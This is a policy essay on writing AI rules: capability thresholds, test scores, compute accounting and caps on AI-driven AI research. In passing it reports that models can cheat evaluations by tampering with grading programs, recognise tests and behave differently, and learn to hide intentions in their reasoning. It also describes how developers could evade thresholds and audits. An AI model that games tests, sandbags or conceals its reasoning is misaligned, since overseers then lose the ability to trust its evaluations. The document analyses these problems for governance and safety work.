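When a rule takes effect also depends on how much certainty it requires. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, its next model, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. A rule that applies when a developer "cannot rule out" an ability would have taken effect more than three weeks before one that waits for confirmation. Under such a rule, doubt about a system's abilities leads to restrictions on the developer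 rather than risk to the public.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could significantly help stronger teams, such as those with expert support, make novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the safety report that accompanies the model) that the model, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. These statements are compatible because CB-2 also requires the weapon to be novel, so the judgment depends heavily on what counts as novel.

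Another Anthropic threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI research, or roughly two years of progress in one. Testing the system can't establish this, because someone has to estimate how fast the research would have gone without the AI.

All these thresholds describe abilities without specifying which test scores would prove them. This gives a company room for judgement, but a fixed score also has problems. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A passing score of 50% would have seemed far off in August, but OpenAI's models would have passed it by November. OpenAI did not treat a new model as High in cybersecurity until the following February, so it did not consider even 76% on this exercise enough.

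### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments in which the player gets no instructions and must work out the rules by acting. People can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another one. A harness is the software around a model that shows it the task, stores what has happened so far and passes on its actions. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the other used features OpenAI designed to manage what information is available to the model.

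Both scores are legitimate. ARC Prize uses 62.7% to compare companies, but a rule about danger should use the higher score, because anyone misusing a model will choose the software that works best.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR estimates the horizon by giving the model many tasks that skilled people have been timed on, fitting a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finding the task length at which that chance is 50%.

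METR's estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, meaning that it got credit without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the program that marks the answers. The estimate was 11.3 hours with those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them left out, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes.

Invented thresholds of 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and 40 hours on METR's measure, about a working week, give these results:

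| Model and measure | Choice made by the tester | Score | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness | 62.7% | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Harness with OpenAI's features | 99.9% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon | Strictest scoring of cheating | 11.3 hours | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon | Intermediate scoring | 71 hours | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon | Most lenient scoring | Over 270 hours | Yes |

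With a threshold of 100 hours, the intermediate result would change to "no". METR had also warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so neither of the two higher figures was a safe basis for deciding a legal question. Before writing a threshold into law, a drafter should check that the test can measure ability near it.

How to score a model that cheats on a test depends on what the rule is for. If the rule concerns useful work, a faked result is a failure. If it concerns hacking, a model that breaks into the marking program has shown the ability being tested, so recording a failure would be perverse. A sensible rule would require the tester to report the score with cheating counted as a failure and with it counted as a success, and to describe the cheating separately.

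### How a developer can stay below the line

The simplest way to evade the threshold is weak elicitation. A developer can give the model one attempt, a short time limit and no special tools, then truthfully report that it ran the required test. It could also keep either model in the table below the threshold, without changing the model, by choosing the standard harness or the strictest scoring.

A developer can also test an early version of a model. If a rule requires a test "before release" but doesn't specify which version, the developer can test the model in March, improve it with reinforcement learning, and release it in June with the March result. Officials seem to have anticipated this in the White House's voluntary testing scheme, since they encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Requiring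 a new test after any substantial further training would solve most of the problem, although people would then argue over what counts as substantial.

Splitting an ability between a model and its tools is harder to prevent. Suppose a model alone finds 10% of the security flaws in a test, a separate scanning program finds 15%, and the two together find 70%. A threshold of 50% for "the model" covers neither, so the developer can sell both. OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical avoids this because it is based on what the model can do "with the right tools and access". But a developer can't test every tool its customers might add later, so such a rule has to specify which tools count, such as those the developer supplies and those that are widely available.

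Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which may lower their scores without any decision by the developer.

Any of these practices can also be innocent. Thorough elicitation is slow and expensive, so a team in a hurry may run a weak test. An inspector should therefore compare the safety tests with the tests the developer runs for its own purposes. If the marketing department reports the best of ten attempts and the safety report gives the result of one, haste probably doesn't explain the difference.

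### When the developer can rewrite the threshold

A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them, as Anthropic did when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the original 2023 policy relied on "if-then" commitments, under which Anthropic would introduce stronger safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. In October 2024 Anthropic restated its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

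Anthropic had already adjusted its thresholds in 2025. According to its change log, it split its threshold for AI research in two and added one for models that could help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Changes like these can make a policy more precise as the company learns more.

The 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separated the company's own plans from its advice to the industry. It presents a table of capability thresholds and safeguards as recommendations for all developers. The news site Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

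One reason Anthropic gave was that the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* (2026). AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review* describes growing uncertainty within the company about when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic also argued that a company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone, and that pausing would do little good if less careful rivals carried on.

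The thresholds are ambiguous, and that should worry anyone drafting a capability trigger. If the company that wrote a threshold and built the model can't tell whether the model has crossed it, a regulator will struggle too. But ambiguity alone is a reason to test more or act earlier, not a reason to drop the promise to pause. The company had to drop that promise because of the argument about rivals, which would have been just as true if the thresholds had been clear.

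Anthropic made the change openly and broke no law. Still, a threshold is a weak restraint if the company it binds can loosen it as its models get closer to it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is also rewriting its framework as its models approach or cross the original thresholds. OpenAI announced tougher safeguards at the same time, so rewriting a policy does not necessarily weaken it.

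California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification. That exposes a weaker policy but doesn't stop it from taking effect. A stricter statute could hold the developer to the version in force when it began training a model, while letting changes that add protection apply immediately. The naval treaties, by contrast, were too hard to change, because Japan could block any change it disliked.

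### Outside testers, fixed methods and safety margins

Outside testers remove the developer's control over the result if they have good access and the right task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in late 2026. Depending on the work, they can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

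This is much more access than outsiders used to get. But as ITPro describes their work, none of the four decides whether a model has crossed the High or Critical threshold. OpenAI also chose the evaluators, and it can presumably choose different ones next time. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, does not change that. It commits them to independent assessments of their safety practices, but the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes it as still industry self-regulation.

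Competitors could test each other's systems, since each would want to find the other's mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to do this earlier in 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. But competitors might learn to be lenient with each other, so it would be safer for a public body to assign and pay the testers.

An elicitation standard would fix the number of attempts, the tools, the time and the amount of fine-tuning used in a test. This would make results comparable and prevent developers from testing with little effort. But the standard would go out of date quickly. If someone published a much better way of using models in hacking, tests run to last year's standard would understate what every model can do. The standard should therefore set a minimum, and developers should also have to report any higher score their own staff have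 obtained.

Using several tests makes it harder to do badly on purpose, but the drafter has to decide how to combine their results. Suppose three tests have independent errors, and each has an 80% chance of detecting a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless one.

| Rule applies if the model passes | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three tests | 99.2% | 27.1% |
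| All three tests | 51.2% | 0.1% |

A developer would naturally lobby for "all". The figures for "any" are too optimistic, however, because weak elicitation would spoil all three tests together.

With a safety margin, the rule applies at a score below the one thought to be dangerous. The earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set its margin in words, letting the company keep to its lower standard of protection only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. OpenAI went further in December 2025, saying it was planning as though each new model could be High in cybersecurity. That was wise, because its test score had jumped by 49 percentage points in three months, and a single release would have crossed a ten-point margin. A wide margin covers many harmless models, so, like a low compute threshold, it best suits a rule that at first requires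 only more tests.

### The framework the White House kept private

In June 2026, President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) ordered officials to create a classified process to measure the cyber abilities of AI models and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the decision. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

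Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and other companies saw it at a meeting. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or where its thresholds lay. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed its coverage as an open question.

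If the test questions and the threshold score are secret, a developer can't train a model to do badly on the questions or stop just short of the threshold. Publishing the questions might also teach an attacker something. But secrecy also prevents a small laboratory from planning for the rule, and it may learn that its model is covered only after spending millions on it. The order gives developers some notice by letting each one ask whether a model under development qualifies, but this doesn't help outsiders judge whether officials treat similar models alike.

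The scheme's text expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and the lack of notice would matter less if the scheme were also voluntary in practice. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that it works as compulsory approval. It points out that the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. If refusing to take part can prevent a company from releasing a model, the company needs to know the rule in advance.

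The framework document is private, but sources told Axios that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and that it excludes open models. A developer can therefore avoid the framework without knowing the secret threshold by publishing its model's weights, even though a model released that way cannot be recalled.

The government could keep the test questions secret and publish nearly everything else. Driving tests work like this. Learners know what they must be able to do, what score they need and what happens if they fail, but they don't see the examiner's route beforehand. For AI, a public rule could name the ability, describe the kind of test, set the passing score and provide an appeal. Officials would classify the questions and change them regularly.

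### A limit on how well a base model predicts

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay from late 2026 by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a different measure. Before a developer turns a model into a chatbot or trains it to reason, it has a base model that predicts the next token in a text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts. For each token in a text that the model has not seen, the tester records the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then takes an average over all N tokens:

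log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of ln p

If a model assigned probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% to the correct tokens in a three-token text, its log-perplexity would be (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 ≈ 0.77. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

Pachocki reports a perplexity score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and 0.91 for GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47% as the score fell from 0.99 to 0.76. Pachocki expects further major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they have better ways to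 understand and monitor AI behaviour. He set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Such a limit would hold up better than a compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, because it would still apply to a developer that reached 0.70 with a tenth of the computing. The measure also doesn't require anyone to guess which dangerous ability will appear next.

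The most serious objection, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that perplexity misses improvements made after pre-training. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became far more capable in those years, mostly through reasoning and other later training, and a perplexity limit would have captured almost none of that improvement. A developer facing such a limit could stop pre-training just short of it and substitute spending on reinforcement learning.

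Comparing different companies' models is also difficult. OpenAI measured its models on internal code that outsiders can't normally use. Microsoft got permission to use it and reported a score of 0.819 for one of its base models. That score was directly comparable with OpenAI's because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way, but most companies don't. Suppose model A scores 0.80 with tokens that average four bytes of text, and model B scores 0.90 with tokens that average five. Dividing each score by the bytes per token, and by 0.693 to convert it to bits, gives 0.29 bits per byte for A and 0.26 for B. Lower is better, so B is the better predictor despite its higher original score.

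Even with a comparable score, regulators would have to space the limits carefully. No model can reach zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low the score can go. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger gains in ability as models approach that floor. If so, equally spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability between safety checks, so the limits would have to get closer together. Regulators would also still need to test directly for dangerous abilities, to catch what developers add after pre-training.

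## Limiting the use of AI to build AI

A perplexity limit would restrict how capable a model becomes, however its developer built it. Other proposals from 2026 would instead limit how far companies can use AI systems to do AI research. The aim is to slow or prevent recursive self-improvement (RSI), the loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones.

Companies already use AI heavily to build AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Writing code, suggesting experiments and checking results are everyday uses of AI, but they are also steps in building AI. A rule therefore has to either distinguish the uses it permits from those it limits, or limit total use.

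### California's proposed cap

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that Governor Newsom of California released in November 2026, recommends a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement (RSI). The governor's summary defines RSI as a scenario in which an AI model can design its own successor "without human input".

Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk and supports the plan, describes it in more detail in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Every quarter, companies would report how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AIs doing AI research. If the state judged the risk unacceptable, it could cap that share, or effectively ban the practice by setting the cap at zero.

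The definition fits the cap poorly because it describes an end point at which people are no longer needed, while the cap covers something companies do now with people still involved. If a statute applied the cap only to RSI as the summary defines it, a company could avoid the cap by keeping one person in the process. The cap would work better if legislators tied it to the share of computing and defined "AIs doing AI research" separately.

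That phrase can also be read in two ways. Suppose a group of AI agents uses 1,000 hours of chip time to write code, then launches experiments that take another 49,000 hours. The company would report 2% of the total if the law counts only the computing that runs the agents, and all of it if the law also counts the experiments. A company would prefer the first reading, so the statute should say that computing used by any job an AI launches counts.

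None of this is law yet, and the cap may not make it into a bill. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the report's proposals on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown, but Wiblin points out that he did not mention the cap.

A California law might also come too late. By default, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, and Wiblin thinks full RSI might become possible by the summer of 2027. Legislators could make the law effective on signature, but that takes a two-thirds majority in both houses. In a special session they would need only a simple majority, and the law would take effect about three months after the session ended. Companies might then challenge it in court, where Wiblin expects them to argue that California is restricting free speech or regulating beyond its borders, and that the shutdown power denies them due process.

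### Four cases for testing a definition

Definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) differ over how much of the work an AI has to do. Anthropic describes full RSI as systems that can fully build their own successors. Wiblin sets a slightly lower bar, which is that AIs do "essentially all" of the work. Anthropic also publishes a measure of degree, and reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude can count as leading work even when people supervise it.

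*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in August 2026, uses much broader wording. One of its proposed rules would apply to any AI research "conducted or assisted by" an AI. The table applies three of these definitions to four cases that a regulator would probably meet. It treats California's definition as a rule about what companies do, although "can design" could also refer to an ability that nobody has used.

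| Case | California: AI designs its successor "without human input" | Anthropic: Claude "leads" the work | AI Futures Project: AI conducts or assists the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI writes code and a person approves it unread | Probably not covered, since approval is a kind of input | Probably covered | Covered |
| An AI proposes experiments and people run them | Not covered | Unclear, since choosing the experiments might count as leading | Covered |
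| A contractor runs the loop | Covered if the model designs its own successor | Not covered, since the figure is for Anthropic's research | Covered if the rule binds the contractor |
| The company calls the work safety research | Covered if a successor results | Depends on what the company counts as AI research | Covered unless the rule exempts safety research |

California's definition is the easiest to escape. A company could have a person approve the AI's work without reading it. It could also keep two families of models and have each design the next version of the other, so that neither designs "its own successor". Wiblin's wording would cover the unread approval, but somebody would have to decide how to measure "essentially all", since people may work most of the hours while the AI makes every important decision.

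Anthropic's measure can show a trend long before AI development is fully automated, so it is useful for disclosure. It would be a weak legal trigger because the company controls it. Anthropic made the ratings with its own models, and a small change in the definition of "leading" could move the result across a threshold.

The AI Futures Project's wording leaves the fewest gaps, but it also covers an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a typo in training code. It would be far too broad for a ban on all AI help. The group uses it for a milder rule that would still let companies use older models.

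The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, looks at how people and AI systems share the work of building AI. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and asks which ways of sharing the work call for stronger safeguards. Under this approach, using a coding assistant could count as routine if engineers read its work, but would not if they approved it unread. An inspector could find evidence of unread approvals in the number of changes an engineer approved. An engineer who approved 400 in an eight-hour day spent an average of at most 72 seconds on each, and probably didn't read them properly.

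### Waiting periods and limits on newer models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

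Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's promise. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will keep it out of research "aimed at" making later models more capable. Häggström considers this delay absurdly short. If six more generations of Claude followed once recursive self-improvement takes off, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the delays would add only 84 days in total.

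A statute could not safely copy the promise. Developers often keep fine-tuning a model for months, so they could argue about when training ended. A company could also run its usual safety tests during the 14 days, so the wait might hardly slow it down. The words "aimed at" make the rule depend on purpose, so a project labeled as safety work would fall outside it even if the results later improved the next model.

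Longer waits have less effect than their length suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added a waiting period to the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI might advance. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is short because researchers spend the wait using the best existing AI model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The figures depend on the assumptions of a single forecasting model, but the reason the delay is short would apply in most others.

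The AI Futures Project has proposed a stricter version, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Suppose a company trains a better model every two months. A 14-day wait would make its researchers use the previous model about a quarter of the time, while the nine-month rule would mean they always work with a model about five versions old.

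Under the nine-month rule, the public would also normally get a model before the company could use it in research. This would reverse the present order and give outsiders time to find the model's faults. The group argues that people who doubt that RSI will be fast should find the rule easy to accept, because if progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one and companies would lose little by using it. But a drafter would have to state whether fine-tuning restarts the nine months. Otherwise a company could keep improving an old model and rely on the date of its original training.

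The same proposal includes limits on how companies divide their computing. They might have to use at least 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The strictest limit would require them to use all of it for serving outside customers. That would stop frontier training, though a company could prepare for the limit by generating training data.

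Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, goes further than Amodei. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies build AI in the fastest and easiest way they can. He thinks they should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later if necessary. He is also concerned about training itself, which rewards models for high scores and so can teach them to cheat. The slowdown he has in mind would therefore have to restrict training as well as the use of AI in research, because a company limited only in its use of AI could still produce the same kind of model with human researchers.

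The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would make any limit conditional. The government would first specify which automated research is likely to pose severe risks and set capability thresholds for it. If a company crossed one, the rules would encourage it to move resources from that research into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. This postpones the burden of a limit until there is evidence of danger, but it depends on measuring capabilities, which is difficult.

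### How Dean and Larsen would count research

Any limit on a share of computing needs accounts of how computing is used that outsiders can trust. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on 17 November, sets out a plan for such accounts. Under the plan, the accounts include all computing that makes models more capable, whether people or AIs direct the work. The total therefore doesn't depend on who proposed an experiment or whether the person who approved it read the proposal.

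The company starts by logging everything it runs, measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). Each entry records the kind of chip and the time. For research, it also records the owner, the code and data, any AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started. For a model answering questions, it records the user, the model, the amount of text and whether the output feeds into training. The company also keeps the text, unless it has agreed with the customer not to store any.

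The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the work into capabilities and non-capabilities. Capabilities work includes experiments to improve algorithms, making or filtering training data, training better models, and running AI agents that help with any of these. The company also estimates how much computing capacity is idle because chips are broken, newly installed or held in reserve.

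Dean and Larsen give an example of the result for a company under no limit:

| Use of computing | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers, with the output not used in training | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the output used in training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Adding the customer output used in training brings the capabilities share to 66%. In the example of a company that has slowed down, capabilities research takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

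The company publishes these shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its likely errors and the rates it used to convert between chips. It also describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be selected. At first the disclosure could be part of the safety framework that SB 53 requires. Dean and Larsen want it to move quickly to a channel with real liability, such as financial reporting, so that executives have a strong reason to check the figures.

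SB 53 frameworks look like a weak starting point. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the law and has a separate policy that it treats as its real one. A company could likewise keep one set of compute accounts to satisfy the law and another that it treats as the real one.

Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. The sample of 30 projects helps to catch large-scale cheating. If a fraction x of the computing in the non-capabilities group is really capabilities work, the chance that at least one such project appears in the sample is roughly

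1 − (1 − x)^30

The chance that the auditor's sample includes a mislabelled project is 96% if a tenth of the group is mislabelled, but only 45% if a fiftieth is. The auditor must also recognise that the project is mislabelled, which is hard if the company wrote a misleading description.

Dean and Larsen accept that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit would put companies under pressure to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. That estimate can hold only if auditors can independently check the company's classifications and the log is complete, since every percentage leaves out chips that are not in the log.

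An error of 6% might also be larger than it sounds. If it means six percentage points of total computing, a company that reports using 20% for capabilities research could be using 26%, nearly a third more. That might be tolerable, but under the AI Futures Project's allowance of 5%, a company that reports 5% could be using 11%, more than double the limit.

A cap on the share of computing used for capabilities research also loosens as a company grows. Lowering the share from 66% to 20% cuts that research by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total computing doubles every year, the research returns to its original amount after about 21 months, even at 20%. This would be drift, since companies buy more chips for many reasons. Legislators could prevent it by also capping the absolute amount, or by lowering the permitted share as the total rises.

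### Outside computing and relabelled research

The two kinds of cheating that worry Dean and Larsen most are moving the work to somebody else's computers and calling the work something else. A company can do either without telling an outright lie.

Suppose a company uses 1,000,000 GPU-hours in two weeks and reports 200,000 of them as capabilities research, which is exactly the 20% limit. It also pays a contractor to have AI agents attempt millions of programming problems and send back the best attempts as training data. The agents use 100,000 GPU-hours at a cloud provider that the company doesn't own. The true share is 300,000 out of 1,100,000, or 27%, but the share calculated from the company's log is still 20%.

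The contractor might instead buy the 100,000 hours from the company itself, as an ordinary customer. The true share would then be 30%, and the hidden research would appear in the accounts as work for customers, which the limit was meant to encourage. The log has a field for customer output that feeds into training, so an honest company would reveal the arrangement, but a less honest one could claim that it had only bought a data set.

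Dean and Larsen propose that companies state explicitly in each disclosure that they are not doing this. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy any AI-generated data from outside or train on anything kept from customer traffic. Checking compliance with this ban is much easier than tracing where each data set came from, since an auditor need only find one forbidden purchase. But the ban would also stop many innocent purchases, because developers routinely buy training data that somebody made with the help of AI.

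Relabelling is harder to prevent because much research serves two purposes. A method that stops a model from cheating on programming tests makes it both safer and better at programming. Dean and Larsen resolve most of these cases by counting work as capabilities research if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also improves safety. But elsewhere they define other research as having "minimal" effects on capabilities. A company would claim that its research had "minimal" effects, so a statute should use only one of these tests.

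They admit that they can't define capabilities research crisply, but they think the exact definition matters little. What matters is that work outside the capabilities group can't produce large gains in capability. A simple formula shows why they focus on this spillover. If C is the share of computing spent on capabilities, S the share spent on safety, and r the fraction of the safety work that spills over, then

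effective capabilities share = C + r × S

The AI Futures Project assumes that 25% for safety research would have the same effect on capabilities as another 5%, so r is 0.2. With C at 5%, the effective share is 10%, twice the official limit. If a company relabelled projects until r reached 0.5, the effective share would be 17.5%.

Blocking spillover is a better aim than perfecting the definition, because an auditor can check where a project's results go more easily than why somebody started it. If developers use code or data from a safety project to train the next model, the log should show it. But the log won't record a scientist telling a colleague about a faster training method she found during a safety experiment.

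The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the results of their safety research and most of its code. A company that disguised capabilities work as safety research would pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. The required share of computing would start at around 5%, low enough to do little harm if a company misused all of it, and rise towards 25% if the requirement worked. But companies would keep their best code out of projects they had to publish, so they might learn less about their real systems from the safety research.

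A ban on grading a model's written reasoning during training would be a much narrower rule on technique, but it would have the same trouble with indirect effects. People can check this reasoning for signs of cheating. OpenAI hides it from the automated graders that score answers during training, so that a model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent. As a reason for caution, Christiano points out that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. But a ban would still leave some pressure on the reasoning. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training it to give answers without signs of cheating may also remove those signs from its reasoning. Developers may also read the reasoning themselves and discard versions of a model that look bad, which favours versions that hide their intentions. Because the reasoning could still be unreliable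 under a ban, a law would be more useful if it also required regular tests in which researchers train a model to misbehave and check whether its reasoning still reveals the misbehaviour.

### The case against limiting AI research

Critics can fairly say that nobody knows how to measure what these rules would limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns, in discussing one proposed framework, that metrics for recursive self-improvement do not yet exist and that the methods will take years to build. The AI writer Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier either, although he still prefers pacing to a pause.

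This is a strong objection to a law that depends on the term "recursive self-improvement", but a weaker one against compute accounts. A company already has to know which jobs run on its chips, and an auditor can classify most of them without deciding whether recursive self-improvement has begun. California could require disclosure first and delay the cap until it had seen a year of figures. But companies would know what the figures were for, and might settle on convenient classifications during that year.

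A limit could also reduce safety research. Under Dean and Larsen's broad definition, a safety project with some benefit for capabilities would compete with ordinary capabilities work for the same 20%, and a company under commercial pressure might cut the safety project. An exemption would protect the project but give companies a reason to relabel capabilities work as safety research. The AI Futures Project wants exemptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too easy to evade. A guaranteed minimum for published safety research seems better, because a company gains little by hiding profitable work in research it must publish.

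In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm. They think it unclear how much automated research will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be, and they worry that governments would regulate badly. They would accept only measures that target serious and irreversible harm, do little damage if the danger proves unreal, and don't put more cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage. Quarterly disclosure could meet these conditions, but a cap would be harder to justify under them because companies would lose research even if the danger proved unreal.

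The most common objection is that if only American companies limited their research, Chinese companies might overtake them and take less care. A real slowdown would need several laboratories in several countries to agree. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic has understated the extraordinary barriers to controlling this technology.

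ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American laboratories have shown to work, so slower American progress would slow them too. The article concludes that restricting computing or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

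It also points out that each step up in ability takes several times more computing, so giving up a large share of computing sets progress back less than one might expect. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research falls by a factor of 3.3, which is less than two doublings. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, a 60-day wait loses about four months, so a lead of six or seven months would survive even if China didn't slow down at all.

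These estimates are uncertain, and the nine-month rule would make them less reliable. American companies would release models to the public before they could use them in their own research, so Chinese developers could start learning from a new model while its maker was still waiting. A longer wait would therefore need better protection against distillation, or a matching limit in China.

Companies could also try to leave the state or country that imposed a limit. Wiblin doubts that they could do so in time, because they can't move all their researchers out of California in a few months, and the state can regulate companies that do business there wherever they are based. Moving the computing is much easier, since a researcher in San Francisco can run a computing job in a data centre on another continent.

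## Covering every route: chips, rented computing and internal use

The United States restricts sales of powerful computers and chips so that other countries, now mainly China, can't use them for weapons research or advanced AI. But computing crosses borders easily, and for thirty years each new rule has blocked one route to it and left another open, much as the 1899 declaration banned gas shells but not the gas cylinders later used at Ypres.

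### Networks of smaller computers

In the 1990s the American government set its export limits by "composite theoretical performance", an estimate of how many million operations a computer could perform per second (MTOPS). From 1996 an American company needed a licence to sell China a computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS for military use, or above 7,000 for civilian use.

A buyer could get round this by linking several machines that were each below the limit. Sixteen workstations rated at 1,500 MTOPS each have up to 24,000 MTOPS between them. They deliver less in practice, because each spends time waiting for data from the others, but many calculations in physics and engineering divide into parts that exchange little data.

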